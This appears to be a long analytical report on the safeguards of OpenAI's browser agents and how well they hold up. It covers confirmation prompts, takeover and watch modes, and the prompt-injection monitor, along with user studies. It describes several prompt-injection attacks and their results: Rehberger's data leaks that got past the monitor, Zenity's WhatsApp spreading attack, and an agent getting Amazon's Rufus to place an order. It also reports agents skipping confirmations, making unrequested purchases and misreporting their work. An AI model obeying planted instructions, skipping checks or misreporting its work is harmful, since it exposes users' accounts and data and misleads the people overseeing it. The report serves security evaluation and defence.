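OpenAI admitted that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The company said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". It said it had already begun to make the confirmation requirements stricter and to improve the detection of ambiguous situations in which the agent should ask. This suggests that OpenAI saw unclear instructions as part of the problem. If Operator does fail to ask mostly when instructions are unclear, it fails to ask when it is also most likely to do the wrong thing.

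The case is mixed evidence for iterative deployment. The failure came to light while Operator was available only to subscribers paying $200 a month, it cost one of them $31, and OpenAI responded. But OpenAI had already measured how often Operator skipped confirmations, at about 8%, so the release did not reveal the problem. Fowler added a realistic example of how it happens, in which a request moved from searching towards buying and the user had left the room.

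A simple precaution would have prevented the purchase. In *Introducing Operator* (2025), written on launch day, Willison advised people to enter their payment details only once the agent reached the checkout, and to wipe the session immediately afterwards. An agent without a card number can't pay, whether or not it asks for confirmation. This is safer than relying on the agent to ask, but it removes some of the convenience that people wanted from an agent.

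### Whether users catch the mistake

Asking users for confirmation does seem to make them check an agent's work. In the second part of their study, Tang and colleagues asked 22 people to supervise recordings of Operator using the manipulative websites. When the agent explicitly asked for approval, for example before placing an order, participants almost always examined what it had done. At other times, they tended to accept its choices unless something unexpected happened.

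However, users can look at what the agent has chosen and still miss a problem. One participant accepted the rubbish bags the agent had picked, then went back to the website later and realised that they might be too small. A confirmation draws attention to the item in the basket but does little to remind the user of better items that the agent passed over.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how often people catch a bad request. In the study, 80 volunteers in four groups of 20 each approved or denied 12 actions proposed by an agent. Half of the actions broke a restriction that the user had set at the start. Each group saw a different kind of approval prompt. People who saw a conventional prompt, which gave only a short description of the next action, approved 55% of the unsafe requests.

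The other groups saw more information. One group's prompt gave the exact details of the action, such as the file and the recipient. Another group also saw the user's original restriction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The last group saw the same facts, but with a sentence that stated the combined effect of the earlier steps and the proposed action.

The share of unsafe requests that people denied can be used as *c* in the formula. The last column of the table shows how many of the 5 serious errors per 100 tasks would remain with that share and Operator's recall of 92%.

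| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time to decide | Serious errors left per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 2.9 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 2.4 |
| Details, restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 1.9 |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 1.5 |

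On these figures, confirmation would prevent about 41% of serious errors with the plainest prompt and 70% with the best one, well short of OpenAI's 90%. The improvement between prompts is large, but the best prompt's advantage over the full log is much less certain, because the groups were small and the 95% interval for the difference includes zero.

These numbers are a rough guide to *c*, which could be higher or lower for Operator's users. Most of the unsafe requests in the study were harder to spot than a wrong pair of shoes because the problem lay in earlier steps. But half of all requests were unsafe, which gave people good reason to stay alert. Someone whose agent is right 95 times out of 100 has much less reason to look closely. Even when the problem was visible in the request itself, such as a forbidden recipient, people who saw the full log approved 10 of 40 unsafe requests.

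### What the question leaves out

Hossain and colleagues designed their study around a weakness in asking the user to confirm only the next action. They give the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The user expected the auditor to receive a file, and the file's name looks ordinary, so the user has no obvious reason to refuse.

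Operator's rule of asking only before the final step has the same weakness. The agent may have made the mistake much earlier, and the final question may not mention it. In one example that OpenAI published, Operator says it has drafted an email requesting a password reset and asks whether to send it. In another, it says it has selected all the emails under a label and asks whether to delete them. Both questions are clear, but the agent writes them itself, so if it has misread the screen, its question will probably contain the same error.

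Operator sometimes misread screens. When Fowler asked it to find a cheaper internet plan, it offered him one for $13 a month, but the website said the plan would cost $13 less than his current one. Operator had missed the minus sign. Fowler caught the error because the price seemed too low and he checked the browser himself. A user who read only Operator's message would have had no other figure to check it against.

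*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that also asks for approval before irreversible actions. In the paper's first study, one of the twelve participants asked it to put a pizza and two side dishes in an online shopping cart. The agent logged that it had added three items, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

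Other errors were less visible. Participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the right answer.

More explanation from the agent didn't reliably solve the problem. In a second study by the same team, twelve people reviewed tasks the agent had finished, shown with three kinds of summary, and judged whether its answers were correct. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the comparison is loose. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had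 looked reasonable. In a final study, a new design based on these lessons helped people find errors faster but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy, and people who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right.

Misplaced confidence is a problem in programming too, where Codex users review a list of proposed changes before accepting them. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced code with hidden defects. Participants often missed the defects but felt highly confident. They tended to run generic checks that could not have exposed the defects.

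People notice even less when an attacker has turned the agent against them. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents on realistic tasks such as choosing between job applicants, and only 8.6% noticed that an attacker had compromised the agent. The participants were concentrating on their work, so this figure shouldn't be used as the value of *c* for a confirmation prompt. Li and colleagues concluded that warnings work best when they interrupt the user and are quick to check. A confirmation always interrupts, but how quickly the user can check it depends on what it shows. A total price beside the shopping list is much easier to check than a link to forty screenshots. The study also found that security warnings often made people trust the agent more, perhaps because an agent that gives warnings seems careful.

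### Asking earlier, or not leaving it to the model

An agent can ask the user to check its work during a task instead of only at the end. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people use agents, including ChatGPT agent, and seven were unhappy with checking the work only when it was finished. By then, an early mistake might have spoiled everything after it. They built a model that places checks to minimise the total expected time, weighing the time each check takes against the time needed to find an error and redo the work. In a test with 48 people, 39 preferred these intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time on average.

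The checks in that study were meant to get the task right, whereas OpenAI's confirmations are mainly meant to prevent harm, though they could do both. Asking halfway through a grocery order, with ten items in the cart, gives the user a shorter list to check and time to correct the agent's understanding of the task. Because it also adds an interruption, it would make sense for long or expensive orders but very little sense for a small one, such as a pint of milk.

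Another remedy is to stop relying on the model to decide when to ask. Hossain and colleagues built a separate program that records what an agent does, traces where each file came from, and compares the next action with the user's restrictions. They tested it on two small language models that attackers were trying to mislead. When the program could block actions, attacks that ended in a forbidden action fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model also completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120.

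The program never relied on the agent's own account of its behaviour, so failing to ask the user, as Operator did with the eggs, would not by itself have let an agent get past it. Hossain and colleagues suggest having the program block clear violations and ask the user only about uncertain cases. Users would then see fewer questions, and those questions would be more likely to need a human answer.

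This would be harder to build for an agent like Operator. The program in the study could read each action as a structured command that named the tool, the file and the recipient. With only part of this record, it detected 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86% with the full record. Operator worked by looking at screenshots and clicking, and on an unfamiliar website a click's position on the screen may not show that it will place an order.

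## Takeover mode and watch mode

Besides confirmation prompts, OpenAI gave its agents two ways to return control to the user. In takeover mode, the user controls the agent's browser directly, for instance to type a password without sharing it with the agent. In watch mode, the agent pauses on sensitive sites when the user stops watching, so that the user is present while the agent works inside their account.

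### Handing over the browser

OpenAI trained Operator to ask the user to take over when a task needed a login, payment details or the answer to a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Users could also take over at any time. Operator used a browser on OpenAI's servers and viewed pages through screenshots, so a password typed outside takeover mode could have appeared in a screenshot. OpenAI said that Operator did not collect or screenshot what users entered in takeover mode.

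ChatGPT agent worked in much the same way. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, the agent tried to continue where it had stopped once the user handed back the browser. Sometimes it had to set up the run again or ask for another takeover.

Takeover mode has one clear advantage over confirmation, which is that the user performs the step and so doesn't have to catch a mistake by the agent. But the agent still has to ask at the right moment. The arrangement also suits users better than websites. Websites use CAPTCHAs to check that a visitor is human, but the agent continues browsing once the user has solved one.

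Operator also handed back control when it got stuck, which Futurism reported still happened often soon after launch. Early users complained that Operator was too slow, and one Reddit user was annoyed that it had not asked for help. More frequent handovers might have satisfied that user, but they would have made Operator even slower, because the agent waits for the user to respond. A task left unattended can stall at a login screen until the user returns.

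### What the agent can do after a login

The protection ends when the user hands back the browser. The agent hasn't seen the password, but it has access to the account and is taking screenshots again. If a user logs in to an email account so the agent can find a hotel booking, the agent can also open every other message. ChatGPT agent's screenshots stayed in the conversation history until the user deleted them, and OpenAI then took up to 90 days to remove them from its systems.

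Access to an email account can also give access to other accounts, because many websites send password resets there. OpenAI's help page gives the example of an agent that checks a user's calendar and email to plan a group dinner. While looking for a restaurant, it reads a malicious comment telling it to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to an attacker's site. Takeover mode does not prevent this. Willison had already written about data theft from an account that Operator was logged in to in February 2025.

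The login can also outlast the task. Websites keep visitors logged in with cookies, small files stored in the browser. ChatGPT agent kept its cookies between sessions, as Operator did by default. Users could log out of every site with one click in Operator's settings, but Willison pointed out that this is easy to forget.

Suppose a user takes over on Monday to log in to a grocery account, and on Thursday asks the agent to compare recipes. The agent browses recipe sites while still logged in to the grocery account. Because the login is saved, the agent doesn't need a password and has no reason to request a takeover, which would have made the user think, at least briefly, about whether the agent should enter the account.

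### Which sites the user had to watch

OpenAI designed watch mode for sites where a mistake could do more damage, and in January 2025 gave email and financial services as examples. On such sites, Operator paused when the user became inactive or left the page, and the user could resume the run after returning.

Fowler's egg purchase shows why it matters which sites watch mode covers. He was away from his computer when Operator paid, so watch mode either didn't cover Instacart or didn't work. It probably didn't cover Instacart, since a grocery service is neither email nor a bank. But the agent could spend his money there just as easily.

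ChatGPT agent entered watch mode when it used its visual browser in a sensitive context, such as a logged-in email or bank account. The user then had to supervise it for the rest of the run, even after it left that site. OpenAI didn't explain this rule, but it makes sense because an agent that has just read someone's email still has the contents and could type them into a form on the next site it visits.

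The watch mode rule covered only the visual browser. ChatGPT agent could also read Gmail through a connector, and OpenAI did not list watch mode as a safeguard for that route. A user might therefore have to watch while the agent read private messages in the browser, but not while it read the same messages through the connector.

### Mistakes, hostile pages and misuse

OpenAI expected watch mode to help with three risks, but it suits some much better than others. A watching user can stop an agent that is visibly making a mistake, such as attaching the wrong file to an email. In the ChatGPT agent system card, OpenAI also presented watch mode as a backup for when the agent fails to ask for confirmation. By OpenAI's figures, Operator would make about one serious error in every 250 tasks without asking first. Watch mode helps with such an error only if it happens on a sensitive site and the user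 notices in time.

Hostile pages are harder to watch for because the user may not see the planted instruction, and the agent's response to it may look like part of the task. OpenAI described confirmations, watch mode and refusals as "speed bumps for potential attackers". That seems about right for watch mode, since an attacker whose instructions reach the agent during an email task still needs the user to miss what the agent does next.

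The third risk is misuse, in which the user asks for something harmful. Requiring this user to watch doesn't obviously help, because someone committing fraud would be willing to watch the agent do it. When OpenAI updated Operator in May 2025, it listed watch mode as a safeguard against mistakes and prompt injection but not against misuse. It added misuse two months later for ChatGPT agent, without giving a reason. The most likely benefit is that watching takes time, so a scammer can't easily run fifty email accounts at once if each agent pauses whenever its tab is out of view.

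### What OpenAI did not measure

OpenAI reported how often its agents asked for confirmation, but its published safeguard results for Operator and ChatGPT agent give no figure for takeover mode or watch mode. Operator's system card doesn't mention takeover mode. The closest thing to a result for watch mode is a remark about one worrying prompt injection that still fooled the final model in testing. A separate monitor caught the injection, and OpenAI added that watch mode also covered the case. The agent would therefore have paused without a user present, but this doesn't show whether a user who was present would have stopped the attack.

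Takeover mode would be fairly easy to test. OpenAI could count how often an agent stops at a password field and search the stored screenshots for passwords typed by test users. For watch mode, it could measure how many sensitive sites trigger it and how quickly the agent pauses after the user leaves. But the most important measure is how many harmful actions people stop while watching, which would require a study with real users.

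There is reason to expect a low number. In Tang and colleagues' study, people checked Operator's work closely mainly when prompted for approval. Watch mode requires the user's attention but gives them nothing in particular to check. It also can't detect whether they are paying attention. A user who opens the right page and then reads a phone may still count as active, at least for a while.

### Atlas and logged-out mode

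In Atlas, OpenAI's own browser, the agent could work in the user's browsing session and use sites where the user was already signed in, so many tasks no longer required the user to take over to log in. Users could still take over at any time, and OpenAI still protected their passwords by preventing the agent from using saved passwords or autofill.

Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025) reported that OpenAI warned Atlas users that attackers might break its safeguards, access their data or act as them on logged-in sites. OpenAI's main response was a logged-out mode. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, the agent in this mode did not use the browser's existing cookies, and it logged in to accounts only with the user's specific approval.

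Logged-out mode addresses the gap that takeover mode leaves. An agent that isn't logged in to a mailbox can't leak its contents, even if a web page misleads it and nobody is watching. Logged-out mode is the only protection in this section that doesn't rely on the agent or the user noticing something. But it rules out tasks inside an account, which are often the ones people most want to hand over.

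Axios' *OpenAI's new browser sparks privacy, security concerns* (2025) reported on a long post about Atlas's safeguards by Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer. The cryptocurrency exchange OKX reproduced what appears to be the same post. In it, Stuckey recommended logged-out mode for any task that didn't require an account and considered logged-in mode most appropriate for narrow tasks on very trusted sites. He wrote that asking the agent to add ingredients to a shopping cart was generally safer than asking it to review all the user's emails and take whatever actions were needed.

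OpenAI kept watch mode in Atlas but may have narrowed it. The user had to keep the agent's tab active on sensitive sites, and the agent paused if the user moved away. *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) gave only financial institutions as an example of a sensitive site, whereas the system cards for Operator and ChatGPT agent had named email. OpenAI may have stopped requiring users to watch the agent read their email, or it may have left email out for brevity.

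On other sites, OpenAI advised users to monitor the agent but didn't enforce it. Willison complained that Atlas's main defence against prompt injection seemed to be "expecting the user to carefully watch what agent mode is doing at all times".

### Agents that work while the user is away

Watching an agent can take longer than doing the task by hand. Suppose comparing insurance quotes takes 15 minutes by hand, while an agent needs two minutes of instructions and then works for 20 minutes. The user saves 13 minutes if they can leave while the agent works, but loses seven if they have to watch throughout. Operator could also run several tasks at once in separate conversations, but if two of them involved sensitive sites, the user could watch only one, and the other would stop.

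OpenAI's later products moved towards unattended work. In Ars Technica's tests, the Atlas agent's tasks tended to stop after a few minutes (*OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you*, 2026). ChatGPT Work could keep going for hours. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work in July 2026, it also announced Atlas's retirement, and it now directs people looking for ChatGPT agent to ChatGPT Work.

| Product | How the agent got into accounts | What OpenAI said about watching |
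|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | The user took over and logged in | Required on sites such as email and financial services |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | The user took over and logged in | Required for the rest of a run after a sensitive context |
| Atlas, October 2025 | It used the user's open accounts, unless logged out | Required on sites such as financial institutions |
| ChatGPT Work's cloud browser, July 2026 | It could not log in | Tasks could continue after the user left |
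| The same browser, from 25 August 2026 | The user filled in a secure sign-in form | Tasks could continue after the user left |

ChatGPT Work's cloud browser runs on a remote computer. At first OpenAI limited it to public pages, and a task stopped if a site required a login or payment, according to the July version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. Less than seven weeks after the launch, OpenAI let Plus and Pro subscribers use it on some sites that require a login. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* told them they could "hand off a task and step away", but reported no finding from those weeks that made the change safer.

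The new sign-in process improves on the old takeover. Before the user types anything, a second AI model checks the request for signs of phishing, in which a fake page collects passwords. The user can also inspect the site's address and a preview of the form. The password goes straight to the remote browser without the agent seeing it. Takeover mode remains mainly for tasks where the agent gets stuck, and it doesn't always work. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that when the agent asked the reviewer to take over on a Mac, the screen was frozen or the login panel was missing. Takeover worked better on an iPhone.

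Accounts are still at risk after login, even with better password protection, because the cloud browser stays signed in for later tasks until the session expires or the user clears its data. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* points out that a stolen login cookie can open an account without the password or the second security code. The MacStories reviewer signed in on the iPhone and found that the agent could also access the accounts from the Mac.

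OpenAI has also begun to replace takeover for payments. ChatGPT Wallet, which it introduced for dots in November 2026, stores a card and gives the agent a substitute number at checkout. According to *Mga note ng pag-release*, the Filipino edition of OpenAI's release notes, the user reviews the shop, items and total, then approves the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. The agent can't skip this confirmation when it pays through Wallet, and such a check would have helped Fowler.

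Watch mode has no comparable successor. The current version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says that the agent pauses when it needs information, a login or confirmation, and can otherwise continue after the user closes the computer or turns off the phone. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced an end to watch mode, but a browser that keeps working after the user's device is off doesn't require anyone to watch. People who want to follow along can use the browser in ChatGPT's desktop app, where the user and the agent see the same page, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*.

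For unattended tasks, OpenAI relies on the agent to stop and ask the user before taking a serious step. By then the user may have been away for an hour and seen none of the work that led to the question.

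## Hostile instructions on web pages and what live attacks showed

Having the agent ask the user before a serious step helps only while the agent is still working on the user's task, and a prompt injection can change that task. A user who has left the room would have no reason to suspect the change.

### Why prompt injection is hard to stop

A language model receives instructions and data together in one long input, which includes OpenAI's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page. It chooses its next action based on all of it. Developers can label the parts and train the model to follow some of them over others, but this only makes the model less likely to follow instructions in a stranger's text. The problem was especially hard for Operator because it read pages from screenshots, where a shop's own button and a stranger's comment are both pixels.

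Database software once had a similar weakness. If a website pasted a visitor's text into a database command, the visitor could type in a command of their own. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the text separately, so the database never runs the text. That fix is hard to apply to agents, because a useful agent has to follow some of the instructions it reads. A booking form asks for dates in a certain format, and a user may want the agent to carry out the steps in a colleague's email. The agent therefore has to judge who wrote an instruction and whether the user would agree with it, and it will sometimes be wrong.

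A browser agent also weakens the same-origin policy, a long-standing browser protection that stops one website from reading or changing another's content. The policy keeps a malicious page in one tab from reading the bank account open in the next, but an agent may be able to read and type in both. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* that the policy in such browsers is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) treats each website as a separate zone with its own private data, and similarly traces the danger to data that moves between zones without adequate controls.

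### Operator's layers and launch tests

OpenAI didn't expect any single defence to stop every prompt injection, so it gave Operator several. It trained the model to resist planted instructions and added guidance to its prompt. A second model, the prompt injection monitor, read the screen while Operator worked and paused the run if it detected a possible attack. The user could then decide whether to resume. Confirmations and watch mode were further safeguards in case an attack got past both models.

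OpenAI tested the model's own resistance on 31 scenarios in which a prompt injection had succeeded against an earlier version. With no mitigations, the model followed the planted instructions 62% of the time. Prompting alone reduced this to 47%. The finished model still followed the instructions in 23% of the scenarios, or about seven of the 31. OpenAI reviewed these cases by hand and found only one truly concerning, which the monitor caught.

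OpenAI built this test from attacks that had each fooled an older version of the model, yet the newer version resisted 38% of them even without mitigations. Particular attacks evidently stop working as models change, and a serious attacker would write new ones. The mitigations cut the attack success rate from 62% to 23%, which is good evidence that they help against known attacks but doesn't show how well they work against new ones.

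OpenAI also published an example of an injection that it considered mitigated. A user asks Operator to check their email. Operator replies that the user has sent an email linking to a survey they want it to complete, and asks whether to go ahead. Operator stops before acting, but it doesn't seem to recognise the attack, and it repeats the attacker's story in the question meant to protect the user.

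The monitor did much better when OpenAI tested it separately on 77 attacks from red-teaming sessions, in which testers deliberately try to break a system. It caught 76 and missed one borderline case that Operator itself resisted. With so small a sample, the true share of such attacks it catches could plausibly be anywhere from about 93% to almost 100%.

Operator and the monitor are unlikely to fail independently, because an attacker can keep rewriting the text until it gets past both. If they did fail independently, with Operator falling for 23% of attacks and the monitor missing about 1%, only three attacks in a thousand would succeed. The true rate is probably higher.

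New kinds of attack can also get past a good monitor. After discoveries in one red-teaming session, OpenAI raised the monitor's recall from 79% to 99% in a day. Such fast updates are an advantage of running the monitor on the company's own servers. But until testers showed OpenAI what to look for, the monitor apparently missed about one attack in five. OpenAI didn't say whether it measured the 99% on attacks it had kept out of the update. If it used the same attacks for both, 79% may better indicate how well the monitor will detect new kinds of attack.

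### How many alarms would be real

The monitor also flagged 46 of 13,704 screens from normal use, a false-alarm rate of about 0.34%. If each screen is independent, an agent that views 100 such screens in a run has about a 29% chance of at least one needless pause (1 − (1 − 0.0034)¹⁰⁰). False alarms probably cluster on certain websites, so fewer runs would have a pause, but some users would see pauses repeatedly.

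How far a user should trust an alarm depends on how common attacks are. Let *h* be the share of screens that are hostile, *r* the monitor's recall, and *f* the share of ordinary screens that it flags. The share of alarms that are real is then

*rh* / (*rh* + *f*(1 − *h*)).

If one screen in 10,000 were hostile, a million screens would include 100 hostile ones. The monitor would catch about 99 of them, but it would also flag about 3,400 harmless screens, so only about 3% of its alarms would be real. If one screen in 1,000 were hostile, 23% of the alarms would be real.

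OpenAI reported a precision of 90% on the test set, where attacks were far more common than they are likely to be on the web. With 76 attacks caught, that precision implies only about eight false alarms. Precision would be the same in everyday use only if about one screen in 34 were hostile.

A monitor can be worth having even if most of its alarms are false. Resuming a run takes a few seconds, while a stolen login could cost the user thousands of dollars. But the monitor only pauses the run, so its protection depends on users making the right choice. If 97 out of 100 alarms are false, many users will probably learn to resume without checking, even when the alarm is real.

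### Rehberger's attack on the live product

Johann Rehberger, the security researcher who had obtained Operator's system prompt, paid $200 for a month's access to test whether a motivated attacker could get past these defences. He published the results in February 2025 in *ChatGPT Operator*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red.

Rehberger planted instructions on a public web page and asked Operator to look into it, as a programmer might ask an agent to read a bug report. Operator followed the instructions, opening the account settings of a website where the user was logged in and passing private details to a page the attacker controlled. It leaked an email address hidden from other users from a test account on the forum Hacker News, and a home address and phone number from Booking.com. The attack also worked on The Guardian's website and a few others.

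The monitor sometimes paused his attacks, but he found versions that got past it. Confirmation requests didn't stop the leak either. Operator usually asked before changing anything on a website, so his attempts to make it alter account settings mostly failed. The one exception was an early test in which it changed his GitHub status without asking, and he couldn't reproduce that result. But Operator rarely recognised that the steps that leaked data needed approval, too. OpenAI had told it to ask before the final step of any task with outside effects, which should have covered giving a stranger someone's home address.

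When Operator did pause, it usually warned Rehberger only that websites might contain instructions that conflicted with its own, without identifying the site or the text. A user with several tabs open would not know which one to close. Operator also told him to supervise it while it was using GitHub, which is neither an email service nor a bank. He guessed that personal data on the screen, rather than a list of websites, triggered the request.

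Because some of his tests had set off the monitor, Rehberger waited a few days to see whether it would learn from them. It hadn't, and his new attempts often worked at first, partly because he had improved them in the meantime. He sent OpenAI the details and videos about three weeks before publishing. The demonstrations kept working quite reliably for about two more weeks, then the specific attack stopped working. OpenAI did not tell him what it had changed.

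OpenAI had improved the monitor in one day after a session with testers working for the company. In Rehberger's case, the monitor raised alarms on a real attack, but apparently nobody used them to improve it until he reported the problem. Perhaps real attacks are hard to pick out when most alarms are false. Two weeks is still a reasonable time to fix a reported flaw, though Rehberger thought other ways past the defences very likely remained.

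When OpenAI moved Operator to the o3 model in May 2025, it ran the 31 scenarios again. It reported that attacks on the new model succeeded in 20% of them, down from 23%, a difference of about one scenario. The company described the monitor as "the primary layer of defense" and said it was unchanged from the previous Operator. OpenAI may have meant only that the monitor's design was the same, but it reported no new test of the monitor after four months of live use.

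### The automated attacker for Atlas

OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025. Within hours, people showed that a few words in a Google Doc could influence its behaviour, according to Fox News' *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks*. Fortune (2025) reported more demonstrations on social media that week. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, said the company had built rapid response systems to detect and block attack campaigns.

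Two months later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described a more ambitious approach, in which the company used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the Atlas agent. The attacking model proposes a prompt injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent as if the text had appeared on a web page. The simulator returns a record of the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacking model uses this record to revise the injection, and repeats the process several times before producing a final version. Because OpenAI hides the agent's full reasoning from the public, its attacking model has more information to work with than outside attackers do.

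OpenAI said that earlier automated methods had mostly found simple failures, such as an agent producing a particular phrase or taking one wrong step. The new attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. It also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports.

In one attack OpenAI described, the user's inbox contains a malicious email. When the user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email and instead sends a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. In the same post, OpenAI wrote that its agents are designed to ask for confirmation before sending an email, but it didn't explain why this safeguard didn't stop the letter. OpenAI may have tested the model without the product's other defences, or the attack may have bypassed the confirmation step too.

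OpenAI trained a new version of the agent to resist the attacks, strengthened the other safeguards and released the new version to all Atlas users. OpenAI said that after the update, the agent noticed the injection in this example and warned the user. It gave no success rates for its attacker before or after the update. A spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*. OpenAI had published more evidence for Operator, a small research preview, than for Atlas, a browser that could use accounts its users were already signed in to.

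OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and wrote that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had warned earlier that month that such attacks might never be fully mitigated. OpenAI aims to make attacks harder and more expensive, which is how most computer security works. Banks haven't eliminated fraud either, but they know roughly how much they lose to it. Without success rates, Atlas users had no comparable way to judge the risk of letting the agent read their email.

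### Independent tests in 2026

The largest public measurement comes from a competition that Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and usually also leave no sign of it in the agent's final message. This criterion suits unattended agents because the final message may be all the user reads.

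Every model failed against some attacks. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and in 8.5% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were among the more resistant. Attacks on models operating software through a screen, as Operator did, succeeded in 3.13% of attempts overall.

Even a success rate of about 3% can be very useful to an attacker, because a single planted comment can reach many agents. If 1,000 agents read it, about 31 would obey it at that rate. For each model, successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign of levelling off. One template, with only small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, which suggests that many models share a weakness.

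These figures describe models rather than finished products. The organisers had developers switch off their filters, so the competition had no equivalent of Operator's monitor. Contestants could also see the whole conversation and knew exactly which harmful action they had to trigger, advantages that real attackers usually lack. The organisers disabled extended reasoning in most models, and it's unclear how much this affected the results. But each attack had only one turn to work, and an attacker who can adapt over several turns may do better. OpenAI staff were among the paper's co-authors, so the competition wasn't fully independent of the company.

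Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant link between a model's general ability and its resistance to hostile instructions. The model's family and training seemed to matter more. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable model will resist them better. The researchers recommend limiting what agents can do and keeping untrusted text away from the part of the system that decides on actions.

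Roesner and Kohlbrenner, of the University of Washington, studied browser design by testing seven browsers in late January and early February 2026, after OpenAI's December update. In Atlas, they got one website to obtain another site's content, which the same-origin policy exists to prevent. The university reported that four of the seven browsers created openings of this kind. The other three were safer, but their agents could do less.

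OpenAI declined the researchers' report because they had not shown a complete prompt injection attack. The objection is partly reasonable, since the weakness does no harm if the agent never obeys a hostile page. But OpenAI had written in December that some injections will probably always succeed. If so, it needs protections that still work after an injection succeeds, and the University of Washington study found that an important protection did not.

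Attacks on Atlas continued through the summer. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in June the security company LayerX bypassed the guardrails of several AI browsers, including Atlas, and made them leak credentials. In August, another security company, Zenity, presented two attacks on Atlas that it had reported to OpenAI in January.

In Zenity's first attack, a user asked Atlas to sign them up for a newsletter linked on X. Hidden instructions led the agent to open the user's WhatsApp account and message every contact. According to Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*, the message asked them to sign up too, so the attack could spread from user to user.

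In the second attack, the agent put a tablet in the user's Amazon basket and added a new delivery address. OpenAI's safeguards stopped it from completing the purchase itself, but not from asking Rufus, Amazon's AI assistant, to do so. Rufus placed the order.

Reports differ on whether OpenAI has fixed these problems. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* described the vulnerabilities as unpatched and said they had no easy patch, because the attacks use the agent's basic ability to read a page and act on other sites. In Gulf News, OpenAI said it had strengthened Atlas earlier in the year. Both could be true if the updates made the attacks harder without removing the underlying weakness. Zenity found Atlas the best protected of the products it tested, which also included browser agents from Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity.

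### Whether live use taught OpenAI anything new

The Amazon purchase is the best example of something that pre-release tests could easily have missed. Some of OpenAI's testers had attacked Operator on mock websites, and a mock shop would probably not have had an AI assistant that placed orders. As more websites add such assistants, agents will encounter more systems that their developers didn't plan for.

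Rehberger's leak is a weaker example, because he needed only a test account and a web page he controlled. OpenAI could have run the same attack before launch. However, no test before launch could have shown that OpenAI would leave the monitor unimproved for days after it raised alarms on a live attack, because that was a failure in how the company responded to attacks.

The automated attacker is evidence that OpenAI can learn a great deal without live use. It worked in simulation and found strategies that neither human testers nor outside reports had revealed. OpenAI could run such an attacker on each new agent before release and widen access only once the attacker's success rate fell below a published limit. This would have missed the problem with Rufus unless the simulator included it, but it could reduce the number of weaknesses that first appear in live use.

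Almost everything OpenAI is known to have learned about prompt injection came from experts who attacked its products. In December, it wrote that it could copy the techniques of real attackers and train against them, but it gave no example of doing so. The lack of known criminal attacks on Atlas is not very reassuring, because few people used AI browsers and criminals had little reason to target them.

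Ordinary use can show how often agents meet hostile pages and how often users resume a run after a correct alarm, neither of which experts can determine. OpenAI was well placed to estimate both because its monitor read the screen throughout Operator's runs, but the company published neither figure in its two Operator system cards or its December post. A measured rate of hostile pages would replace the guess of one hostile screen in 10,000.

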